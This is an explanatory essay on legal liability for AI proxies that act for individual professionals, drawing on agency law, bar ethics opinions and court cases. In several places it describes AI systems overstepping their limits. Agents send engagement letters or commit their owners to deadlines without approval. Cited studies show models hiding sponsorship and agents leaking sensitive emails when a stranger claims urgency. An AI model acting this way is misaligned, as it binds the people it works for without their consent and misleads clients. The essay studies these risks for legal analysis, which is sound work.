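# Who answers for AI agents that stand in for individual professionals

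## What a professional's AI proxy is, and what it means to answer for it

An AI proxy is an AI agent that speaks or acts in the name of one professional, such as a lawyer, doctor or consultant. Whoever sets it up usually gives it that person's own emails, memos, recordings or interviews, so that it replies roughly as the professional would. An AI agent is software that works towards a goal over several steps and uses other programs on the way. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) uses the example of a trip to explain how agents differ from ordinary generative AI. A generative model can write an itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings and check that they do not clash with the traveller's other plans.

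Some professionals already use such proxies. The law firms Linklaters, Orrick and Dechert use "digital twins" from the start-up Twin1, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Ex-Eigen Team Raises $20m Seed For Twin1* (2026). A twin draws on its user's emails, meetings and documents and responds on the user's behalf, within limits the user sets. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes consultants and executive coaches who send some clients to their AI doubles, and some doctors in China have doubles that answer patients. Sooner or later one of these systems will get something important wrong, in words the professional did not write and for a client the system's supplier never met. It is unsettled who answers for such a mistake, partly because "answering" can mean several things.

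### What separates a proxy from a tool

A professional's AI proxy is meant to work the way that one person works. Lawyers and doctors also use plenty of AI that isn't modeled on anyone, such as research programs that find court decisions the same way for every subscriber. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) studies a wider family of systems that model how someone thinks, and the first part of its definition is that such a system represents a particular person and not a population average. *Work Agents* (2026) usefully distinguishes professional competence, which concerns the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the system represents. Two competent analysts can read the same records and disagree, so a proxy can give sound advice that its owner would never have given. It can also reproduce her habits perfectly and still give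 bad advice.

AI proxies vary in how much they draw on the person they stand in for. The law firm Vorys, Sater, Seymour and Pease modelled AI personas on 19 of its partners. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reports that the firm built them from interviews about the partners' judgment and values, and did not train them on the partners' work product. Vorys worked with a Stanford Law School lab. Its executive director, Megan Ma, calls the method "downloading their brains" (Stanford University, 2026). Twin1, by contrast, takes in the professional's inbox.

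A proxy also answers in the professional's name, so a client who writes to it gets a reply from the professional, or at least from something she has put forward to stand for her. By contrast, *From Role to Person* (2026) proposes "twin agents" that represent a colleague's expertise and way of reasoning but should never impersonate the colleague or commit actions on the colleague's behalf. The "clone agents" of *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) are closer to a proxy. They copy one person's decision logic, voice, appearance and conversational style.

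Most questions of liability about a professional's AI proxy arise because its owner doesn't approve everything it does. Bonagiri and colleagues describe how much she has delegated on two scales, authority and autonomy. Authority is what the system may do. At the low end it only makes suggestions; in the middle it carries out bounded tasks such as booking appointments; at the high end it can commit its owner to decisions, make transactions or disclose information. Autonomy is whether it waits for a request or starts tasks itself. A system with wide authority that acts only on request has what they call "dormant delegated power". A system with high levels of both can start and finish a piece of business before its owner knows about it.

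### Drafting, talking and acting

The Vorys personas are among the milder proxies. Associates and partners use them to refine drafts, test legal theories and spot risks in deals. If a draft is wrong, the lawyer who sends it out has had a chance to notice the mistake.

A professional whose proxy talks to clients cannot read every reply before it goes out and still save time. The Straits Times reports that Greg Buzek, who founded an advisory firm for the retail industry, charges $30 a month for conversations with a chatbot version of himself, and that the executive coach Alisa Cohn refers prospective clients who cannot afford her fee to hers.

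Other proxies take steps with legal effect, such as sending a contract, accepting an offer or filing a document. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), a formal opinion on lawyers' ethics, describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. A lawyer gives an agent the goal of engaging a person as a client. The agent splits the goal into smaller tasks, including drafting an engagement letter, the document by which a lawyer takes on a client. It then sends the letter without consulting the lawyer, because sending it serves the goal. The recipient may reasonably think he now has a lawyer.

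The same system can go from drafting for a professional to talking and then acting for them. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent to help him write drafts, liked the results, and let his more than 1,000 employees use it as a way to talk to him. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that goes further. A designer called Maya has an AI twin that drafts her replies and in time attends minor meetings for her, and it commits her to deadlines she would have questioned.

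American regulators of lawyers have begun to limit what AI agents may do, roughly once the work goes beyond drafting. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids lawyers to let an agent communicate legal advice, file pleadings or otherwise act in a representative capacity without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer. Florida may go further. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, describes a draft opinion under which agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial), and clients should be told when they are communicating with a program. The Florida Bar has not adopted it. A committee is due to vote in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring. The New York State Bar Association's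 *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, contain a guideline on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", separate from the one on supervising nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems.

### The people around the proxy

The professional holds the licence and lends the proxy her name. Her firm or employer, if she has one, usually holds the contract with the client. The supplier sells or hosts the proxy, which it often builds on a general model trained by another company, the model developer. Delphi, for example, is a supplier that turns a customer's content and instructions into a chatbot that talks like the customer. Allaire built his agent without a supplier, using Claude, a model developed by Anthropic. The proxy's actions affect the client and the outsider. An outsider is anyone else who deals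 with the proxy or is harmed by what it does, such as an opposing party or a person who sends an enquiry but never becomes a client.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, divides the parties more finely in its July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who sat in its expert group, summarises the statement in an article for his firm (*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). It lists data providers, developers of foundation models, developers of applications, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. A professional with a proxy is both a user and a data provider, because the system uses her own files as data. A supplier can therefore argue that her emails caused the fault, which it could not do with ordinary software.

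Contracts between these parties can decide in advance who bears some of the risk. A supplier can cap what it will pay, or a law firm can require the supplier to cover its losses. But such terms do not bind consumers or regulators, as the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points out in a 2026 overview of liability for AI agents.

### Four senses of answering

Answering for a proxy can mean having to keep a promise it made or pay damages for a loss. It can also mean being disciplined by a licensing body or a court, with anything from a reprimand to the loss of a licence. Finally, it can mean being blamed by other people, which requires no procedure and can still ruin a practice.

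These can fall on different people. Suppose an associate at a large law firm has a proxy, and it tells a client that the firm will cap its fee at $10,000 and wrongly advises him that a certain contract needs no witness. The client's agreement is with the firm, so the cap, if it is valid, binds the firm. The firm or its insurer pays for the bad advice, and may try to recover the money from the proxy's supplier. The bar can discipline the associate or the partner who should have supervised her, but not the supplier, which holds no licence. The client blames the associate, because she is the only person he has dealt with.

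An August 2026 Solicitors Journal article on AI agents describes a real counterpart in banking. Hong Kong's regulators hold a bank's board and senior management accountable for decisions that AI makes on the bank's behalf, but the article warns that this does not determine who is legally liable for the loss. In Maya's case, Bonagiri and colleagues expect people to blame her because the twin acted "as her", and the platform to deny responsibility because the model personalised itself to her data.

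### The routes the law offers

People cannot sue an AI agent because it is not a legal person. Only a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises as a legal person can owe duties and pay damages. The Solicitors Journal concludes that liability has to move "upstream" to a legal person. An airline in Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. In California, a statute called AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the statute settles how the professional, the supplier and the model developer should share the loss.

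Agency is the law of acting for others. A legal agent is a person who can change the legal position of another, the principal. Actual authority is power to act that the principal gave, in words or by implication. Apparent authority is power that an outsider reasonably believes the principal gave, because of what the principal said or did. Ratification is the principal's later acceptance of an unauthorised act.

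Vicarious liability makes a person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if she is not at fault, as employers are for their employees. The UK taskforce's statement holds that no one can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system as such, though an employer can be for an employee who misuses AI. Someone with a non-delegable duty remains liable for its breach even after giving the task to someone else. An English hospital trust owes such a duty to its patients, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming a defect in a developer's AI tool.

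Malpractice is a professional's failure to show the skill and care of a competent member of the profession, where the failure causes loss. Choosing an unsuitable model or failing to test its output can be malpractice, and Whittaker notes that failing to use AI may one day be malpractice too. Professional discipline does not require an injured client or provide compensation. It is often based on the duty to supervise, which requires a professional to take reasonable steps to ensure that her helpers and tools meet the profession's rules. Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm that a defective product causes. Countries differ on whether software counts as a product.

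### A lost claim

In this invented case, a lawyer who practises employment law on her own has a proxy that answers enquiries in her name. Its supplier tuned it on nine years of her emails and memos, and it runs on another company's general model. One night a man who has been dismissed from his job writes in. The proxy gives him the wrong deadline for filing his claim and sends him an engagement letter. The lawyer approved neither message. The man relies on this deadline, files too late, and loses a claim worth $200,000.

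The letter matters as much as the deadline because it may make him her client, although she has never heard of him, rather than an outsider who got bad information from a lawyer's website. In Oregon, for instance, a lawyer-client relationship depends on the client's reasonable belief that it exists, and the Oregon State Bar warns that a chatbot's conversations could leave a lawyer with the duties of competence, diligence and communication that she owes to clients. He has also lost only money, which lawyers call pure economic loss, and some routes to compensation are less generous for that than for an injury.

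One view is that the lawyer is bound as a principal, because she put the proxy forward in her name and the man had good reason to rely on it. A second holds her responsible whatever the man believed, because her licence carries duties that no machine can take over. A third holds the supplier responsible, because it built and sold a system that could send such a letter unasked. Others would divide responsibility according to who controlled what went wrong. Another view is that there may be a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly or practically be held to account. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), gives one reason to take this possibility seriously. An agent may spread a task over thousands of subagents, and afterwards no human can easily reconstruct what happened. Some people who share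 that worry want to hold the AI itself to account.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the lawyer could have supervised a system she acquired so that she wouldn't have to read every enquiry. It is also about whether nine years of her own emails make the proxy's mistake more hers than the same mistake by a stranger's program would be. A judgment against her is worth little to the man if she has no insurance that covers it and the supplier's contract protects the supplier from claims.

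## The view that the professional is bound as a principal

The man in the invented case lost his claim because he trusted a message sent in the lawyer's name. Those who would bind her as a principal rest their argument almost entirely on this. They reason that she chose to have a proxy answer her enquiries and benefits from it, since it can bring in clients while she sleeps, so she should also bear its mistakes. Agency law has long applied this reasoning to human representatives. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who says the foundational principle of agency law is that people who choose to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable results.

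There is also a practical argument, which Desai and Riedl (2026) make in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. If principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest, outsiders would stop relying on agents, and nobody could do more business than they could handle in person. If a lawyer could choose which of her proxy's promises to honor, people would soon stop wanting to deal with it. The man could also do little to protect himself because, unlike the lawyer, he could not see the proxy's instructions or test it before he wrote.

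Most of the American rules are in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts often follow it, although it is not legislation. The rules are easiest to understand by supposing that a human assistant, rather than a program, wrote the two messages to the man.

### What the lawyer authorised

A legal agent has actual authority to do something if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to do it. Nobody can spell out every step, so the authority also covers whatever the task requires. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. His employer gets on the phone before he can ask any questions. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal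 service $75. He probably had authority to do this, because the job was urgent, FedEx is a common choice and she had not told him how to send it.

Suppose, then, that the lawyer told an assistant to answer enquiries. Telling a dismissed employee when he must file is central to that job, and the assistant stays within his authority even if he gets the date wrong. His authority to send the engagement letter is more doubtful. A lawyer must check that she isn't already acting for the other side before she takes on a client, and an assistant who knew this could hardly think that answering enquiries included signing people up. But if she had regularly let him send the standard letter after a promising first exchange, he had implied authority to send this one.

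A proxy's settings would be part of the evidence of what the professional wanted. Desai and Riedl put much weight on application programming interfaces, the channels through which one program sends requests to another. A lawyer can prevent her proxy from emailing letters by never connecting it to her outgoing mail, a control she doesn't have over a human assistant. But a connection doesn't prove authority, just as having a key to the safe doesn't give a receptionist authority to lend out the money. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical protocols can establish that a program had permission to act, but not under what legal authority it did so.

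### What the man could reasonably believe

The man doesn't know what the lawyer told her assistant, and under the doctrine of apparent authority he doesn't need to find out. He only needs to reasonably believe that the assistant may act for her, and to be able to trace that belief to something she herself said or did. In England and Australia, the doctrine is usually called ostensible authority, and the test is much the same.

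An agent can't create apparent authority by his own assurances, so the proxy's statement that it is authorised to accept new clients adds nothing. The apparent authority comes from the lawyer's decision to put the proxy on her website, under her name, to deal with people who want a lawyer. Someone who writes to a law office and gets an engagement letter back has little reason to suspect that the office didn't mean it. A clear notice that the proxy cannot accept clients would weaken that person's case. So would anything odd in the exchange itself. For example, a visitor who kept typing instructions until the proxy offered to take his case for one dollar could not claim that he reasonably believed the offer was genuine.

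If the man had no sign that he was writing to a program, he may have thought he was writing to the lawyer herself. In that case he had no belief about anyone's authority to act for her, so strictly speaking the doctrine of apparent authority doesn't apply. It would be strange if his mistake left her better off. The simpler ground for binding her is that she let the message go out as her own.

A newer problem arises when a proxy deals with another program and presents a digital credential stating what it is allowed to do. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether such a credential counts as a representation by the principal, including when it misstates the authority she granted.

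### Accepting the letter afterwards

Suppose the lawyer finds the engagement letter the next morning. She ratifies it if she shows that she agrees to be bound, or if she acts in a way that justifies others in assuming she does. Asking the man for his documents or banking his deposit would be enough. She must know the material facts, so leaving the file unopened does not count as ratification. But if she knows that she lacks some of those facts and goes ahead anyway, she may have to bear the risk. She must also accept the whole transaction or none of it, so she cannot take the fee and refuse the work.

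Businesses that use AI already do something like this. Desai and Riedl mention the head of an online company who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools sometimes quoted to customers.

Ratification takes effect from the date of the original act, which could matter a great deal in the man's case. Suppose the letter goes out on Monday, the true deadline passes on Wednesday, and the lawyer takes up the case on Friday. If she ratifies the letter, she counts as having been his lawyer on Wednesday, when the claim was due. If taking up the case made a new contract instead, she became his lawyer after the deadline had passed, and he can complain only about the bad information.

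### The wrong deadline

He needs a tort for the bad information, meaning a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. Negligent misstatement fits best because it covers careless false information on which someone reasonably relies, and it is one of the few torts that can compensate pure economic loss.

An employer is vicariously liable for torts that her employees commit within the scope of their employment, which broadly means while doing the work she gave them and not some business of their own. Under a separate rule in the Restatement, a principal is also liable for a tort that her agent commits in communicating with an outsider, if the agent had apparent authority to make the communication. If a human assistant had given the man the wrong date, the lawyer would probably have to pay under either rule, even if she had chosen the assistant carefully and trained him well. This makes vicarious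 liability valuable to the man, who has no way of knowing how she set up her office.

### Whether a program can be an agent

All this assumed a human assistant. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act for her and under her control, and the other agrees to do it. A program is not a person and cannot agree to anything. A comment on section 1.04 therefore says that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." English law is similar. In a 2007 tax case about software for insurance brokers, the High Court said that only a person with a mind can be an agent.

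The American comment is open to challenge. Kolt observes that the words "at present" leave room for another rule as technology advances, and that the comment cites one supporting article and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Matthew Scherer, one of the opposing scholars Kolt quotes, argues that agency law was made for intelligent helpers who use their discretion and sometimes act directly against their instructions. That description fits an AI agent better than it fits a tool such as a typewriter. Anthony Bellia had argued earlier that if bots counted as agents with actual authority, the relationship would no longer be recognisable as agency.

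Whether the proxy is labelled an agent or an instrument affects which defences the lawyer has. According to Blycha and colleagues, principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was never an agency relationship, or that the agent exceeded his authority. If the proxy is an instrument, the lawyer can make neither argument, because its messages are her own acts, like a letter she typed.

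If a court treats the proxy like an agent, the lawyer can again argue that it exceeded its authority, because she set it up to answer enquiries and never authorised it to take on clients. The man must then prove apparent authority. If the proxy were a human agent and the man failed to prove this, he could usually still sue the agent, because agents are liable to outsiders for claiming authority they don't have. Agents can also owe their principals money. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, gives the example of an agent who is authorised to spend $100 on postage, spends $150, and has to cover the other $50 himself. A proxy can't pay anything, so treating it as an agent would give the lawyer a principal's defence and leave the man with no agent to sue.

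Treating the professional as a principal could also reward neglect. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that if liability for an agent's torts depends on how much control the principal exercises, people could avoid it by failing to control their programs. A lawyer would then improve her legal position if she stopped reading her proxy's replies. Some writers would apply agency law more fully as a program becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble, because a principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority.

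Ordinary contract law limits the instrument rule, which otherwise seems to have no limit. If everything the proxy sends were the lawyer's act, a stranger who broke into it and made it send engagement letters to a thousand people could give her a thousand new clients. Under contract law, a forged letter isn't hers, and a recipient can't hold her to an offer that he knows to be a mistake. These limits serve much the same purpose as apparent authority does for human agents, so the two approaches will usually lead to the same answer on contracts. The choice between them matters more in tort claims.

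Neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl propose to make programs legal agents. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems, such as unclear authority and divided loyalty, and says that he does not examine how it applies to AI in court. Desai and Riedl call it a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can build into their systems. They also fear that calling programs agents will lead to legal personhood for software, which would shield the people behind it from liability.

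### What courts and legislatures have done

Air Canada has already tried a similar defence. In 2022 its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled, which the airline's policy did not allow. As Desai and Riedl recount, Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In 2024 it held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

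*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. The airline's argument was weak even under agency law, since a principal normally answers for what its representatives tell customers. The reasoning still matters for the lawyer because the tribunal treated the chatbot as an instrument but also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. A company that could prove thorough testing might have done better.

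American legislation has settled part of the question for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. It can form a contract even if no individual knew what it was doing. The official comment calls the program a tool and says that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The program isn't a legal agent, despite its name. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to courts to adapt the definition.

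So the lawyer can't escape the engagement letter just because she never saw it. The act's rule on errors doesn't help her either. It sometimes lets a person undo an error he made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave him no chance to correct it, but the act has no matching rule for the person whose program made the error. The federal E-Sign Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under these statutes, a contract isn't invalid just because no human took part, but they don't settle whether this letter is attributable to her.

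*Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, concerns the different problem of how to determine what a party knew when programs made the contract. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but no human was involved when these trades were made. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the extreme price for times when market data ran short, and had not known that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so Quoine had no right to cancel the trades.

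That answer suits a program that follows fixed rules. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Blycha and colleagues take from his dissent that crediting a running program with its programmer's intention is a fiction, and that the fiction becomes less plausible the further the program departs from what its operator had in mind. A professional's proxy hardly has a programmer whose intention a court could examine. The lawyer wrote no code, the supplier's engineers may never have thought about employment claims, and nobody had the reply in mind before the man received it.

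This could hurt the man or the lawyer. Suppose he mentions to the proxy that his former employer is a company the lawyer already represents. If a human assistant had read this, agency law would normally treat the lawyer as knowing it too, because a principal is taken to know what an agent learns on the job. If the proxy is an instrument, she has received a message that she hasn't read. Under the uniform act, a message can count as received even if no individual is aware of it, but that doesn't mean she knows what it says.

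There is not yet clearer legal authority on more recent AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let a plaintiff proceed with a claim that a software company was acting as an employer's agent, but the alleged agent is the company, not its program. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues still described the attribution of autonomous systems' conduct as unresolved, citing *Quoine* and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms. They have a stake in the matter because they propose their own registry to tie each AI agent to a legal person, but the two authorities they cite do leave the point open.

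### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Vicarious liability requires someone to have committed a tort, but a program owes nobody a duty of care and so cannot be negligent. The man's best claim therefore seems to have no legal basis if a proxy replaces the assistant.

One reply is to judge what the program did as if a person had done it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Kolt draws on, would ascribe intentions to programs and hold them to objective standards. They argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care. Negligence law already works much like this. If a human assistant gives the wrong deadline, a court asks whether a reasonably careful assistant would have given it, regardless of what the assistant was thinking. It could ask the same about a message an AI agent generated.

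Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that this can work. A duty of care needs a baseline of competent conduct, which human professions have built up through licensing exams, malpractice cases and codes of practice. AI agents have no such baseline, and a court can't learn from a benchmark score what counts as careful. The problem is serious for a general assistant that books trips and sorts email, but much less so for a lawyer's proxy, because the baseline can come from the lawyer's profession, where a competent employment lawyer, for example, knows the filing deadline.

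Cheong and colleagues add that the usual tests for the scope of employment make no sense for software. Courts ask, for instance, whether an employee was serving his own purposes, or whether his drunkenness was a foreseeable risk of the job, as it can be for a sailor but not for a truck driver. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same argument, concludes from this difference between employees and software that it is more natural to count all of a system's deviations as within the scope of employment, which would leave the provider fully responsible.

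Another reply doesn't rely on vicarious liability. It treats the proxy as an instrument, so the misstatement is the lawyer's own and she is liable only if she was careless. A court could find her careless because a careful lawyer wouldn't have told the man that date. Or it could ask, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*, whether she took reasonable care to make the system accurate. If she did, the man bears the loss. An employer can't escape liability for a human assistant's misstatement by showing that it took reasonable care over the assistant, so on Ayres and Balkin's principle the lawyer shouldn't be able to escape it that way either. The as-if-human approach is therefore the more faithful translation of agency law, even though it needs the larger fiction.

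The Restatement also makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt thinks a comparable rule could cover those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but he worries that such liability reaches only foreseeable harm, while these systems are highly unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues answer that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Most people who set up a chatbot for legal enquiries could foresee that it might get a date wrong.

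Kolt sees a further risk in applying the human standard of care to software. Agents with special skills must meet a higher standard, so a system built for one field would have to perform better in that field than a general system. Large developers might then avoid specialised products and leave them to smaller companies that make less safe ones. This concern is mainly about suppliers, since a lawyer must already meet the standard of a competent lawyer, whichever system she uses.

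### The other people who shape the proxy

The most far-reaching criticism is that agency law assumes one principal and one agent who is loyal to her. Cheong and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't hold for AI agents, because several parties shape what a single agent does. The model developer sets the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. A host may add its own policies, and the supplier adds further instructions and tools. The user then writes a prompt, but can't see or change most of what the others have done. Human agents are also influenced by outsiders, but nobody can write directly into their reasoning.

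Each of these companies has interests of its own. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can also interfere. In another study they cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails with sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner described the request as urgent. The lawyer's proxy could have both faults. Its supplier might have tuned it to turn as many enquiries as possible into clients, because that sells subscriptions, and this might be why it sent the letter.

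This is a good reason to doubt that the proxy owes the lawyer anything like an agent's loyalty, but a weaker reason to release her from responsibility. Agency law governs both the principal's relationship with the agent and the principal's relationship with outsiders, and most of the criticism concerns the first. Even a human assistant disloyal enough to take a bribe from a rival firm can still bind his employer to an outsider who didn't know about it. The man with the lost claim needs to show what the lawyer put forward in her name, not that it served her well. Desai and Riedl complain that legal scholarship on AI agents has neglected this protection of third parties.

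An example in *Agents Aren't Agents* supports the claim against the lawyer. An imaginary literary agency, LitAI, assigns each new author an AI agent to pitch manuscripts to publishers. The program can't be LitAI's sub-agent, because a sub-agent must be personally liable and put the author's interests first, and the program can do neither. LitAI can only plausibly be the author's legal agent, with full responsibility for what the program does. The employment lawyer is in much the same position. She offers a professional service in her own name and uses a program to deliver part of it, and the man never dealt with anyone else.

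Once the lawyer has paid, she may want to recover her losses from the other parties. A principal can normally recover from an agent who was careless or disloyal, but the proxy has no money. The company that made the proxy may have money and may have caused the fault, but it never agreed to act as her agent towards the man. Agency law can explain why he may claim against the lawyer, but it gives her no ready claim against the company.

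## The view that a licence carries a duty no machine can take over

Agency law makes the lawyer answer for her proxy because of what the man could reasonably believe about it. The legal and medical professions hold their members responsible more directly, through the licence. A lawyer's licence lets her sell advice that most people may not sell, and in return she must answer for any advice given under it. This makes it much less important whether the man knew he was writing to a program, or whether the program is her agent or her instrument. The Washington State Bar Association, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025), holds that "the lawyer—not the tool" is ultimately responsible for the work.

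### Why the professions hold the licence holder responsible

Most clients can't judge legal advice themselves. A client relies instead on knowing that the lawyer was examined before she could practise and can be stopped if she practises badly. An AI supplier's test scores don't give him comparable assurance. The State Bar of California expects lawyers to make sure that a client understands who is giving the legal advice and how the important decisions in his case are made. An AI agent that replies in the lawyer's name makes that harder, because her name suggests that she thought about his problem when she didn't.

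She also chose the system. Unlike the man, she could ask the supplier how often it gets dates wrong, test it on questions she knows the answers to, and decline to buy it. According to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), choosing a tool without looking into its accuracy may be a failure of competence even if nothing has gone wrong.

Finally, discipline works only on people. A licensing body can reprimand a lawyer, suspend her or end her career, and this influences her because she wants to keep practising. A program has no career to lose, and its supplier usually holds no licence. If responsibility passed to the proxy, lawyers could escape discipline by delegating more.

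The rule that only a lawyer's judgment counts can also be explained by self-interest. Lawyers have a monopoly on legal advice in most of the United States, and the rule protects their fees as well as their clients. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of bans on AI legal advice, but not a good reason to excuse a lawyer who uses a proxy, because her duties come with the monopoly she benefits from.

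### The rules behind the position

American states write their own rules for lawyers, mostly by adapting the Model Rules of Professional Conduct of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body that does not itself discipline lawyers. A few of these rules matter most for a proxy. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which means the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Rule 5.1 requires managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyers in a firm follow the rules, and Rule 5.3 requires the same for helpers who aren't lawyers. Rule 7.1 forbids false or misleading statements about a lawyer or her services.

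The ABA applied the rules to generative AI in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what a tool does and how it can fail, though they need not become engineers. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. They also may not leave it to AI alone to advise clients or negotiate claims. The Florida Bar had taken much the same position six months earlier in *Opinion 24-1* (2024), under which lawyers remain responsible for their work product and professional judgment when they use AI.

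Both opinions date from a time when a lawyer typed a question and got back a draft. She could read the draft before anyone else did, so "verify the output" was sensible advice. An agent that acts by itself may do so before she can check its work. The Supreme Court of California raised this issue in August 2025, when it asked the state bar to consider guidance on AI agents. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, report that a working group then watched live demonstrations and concluded that the more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer owes.

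Little of this is binding on its own. The Florida opinion is marked as advisory. The New York State Bar Association's guidelines don't amend the state's rules, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026). California's committee has proposed new comments on six rules, including 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3, but no changes to the rules themselves, and any change would need the state Supreme Court's approval. A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework written into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. For now, a state can discipline a lawyer under existing rules, and the opinions are evidence of what a reasonable lawyer would have done.

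### Assistant, vendor or tool

The bars agree that the lawyer is responsible, but they differ on how to classify the AI agent. The Alabama State Bar considers AI "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant", to be supervised like a paralegal under Rule 5.3. The ABA made this reading easier in 2012, when it changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance" so that it would clearly cover outside services. But the rule still concerns the conduct of a person, who can understand the duties the lawyer explains to them.

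*New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), an article on the Washington bar's blog, NWSidebar, reads the Oregon opinion as applying Rule 5.3 to the service provider and not to the AI. A lawyer should therefore check the provider's references, security and hiring practices. The Oregon State Bar also wants lawyers to look at any other companies' software the product is built on, which for most proxies includes a model developer's. The opinion is not entirely consistent on this distinction, since it also relies on Rule 5.3 when it advises lawyers to approve a chatbot's autonomous actions.

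California's guidance treats an AI agent most like a tool. A footnote places the supervision of "technological agents" under the duty of competence, while the guidance applies Rule 5.3 to the human staff who work with AI. New York has a separate guideline for agents.

How the proxy is classified affects what a disciplinary panel would ask about the wrong deadline. Under the ABA's version of Rule 5.3, a lawyer breaks the rule if she made no reasonable effort to supervise. She is responsible for the helper's own misconduct only if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. The employment lawyer was asleep when her proxy replied, so a panel would have to look at how she had set it up. Under Rule 1.1, the reply is her own legal work, and the panel would start from the fact that competent employment lawyers know filing deadlines. If the proxy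 is treated as a vendor's product, the panel would look at her decision to buy it. That approach would help the man least if the supplier was reputable and the fault lay in one reply.

California's approach seems the soundest for the content of advice, because it doesn't require pretending that software has professional duties. The comparison with an assistant better explains why she must supervise the proxy, since a program that can send letters, unlike a law book, needs limits on what it may send.

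### What a proxy may not do

The bars also draw different lines around the work itself.

| Bar | Status | Limits on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon State Bar | Formal opinion, February 2026 | A chatbot should not give legal advice; a lawyer should review its communications and approve autonomous actions |
| State Bar of California | Practical guidance, 2026 | No filing or contact with a court on its own; no legal advice or representation without meaningful review |
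| Alabama State Bar | Best-practice guidance, 2026 | No legal judgment, negotiation or strategy; a documented human check before any action on a client's matter |
| Florida Bar, as reported by Robert | Draft opinion, not adopted as of early December 2026 | No depositions, negotiation of claims or other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment |

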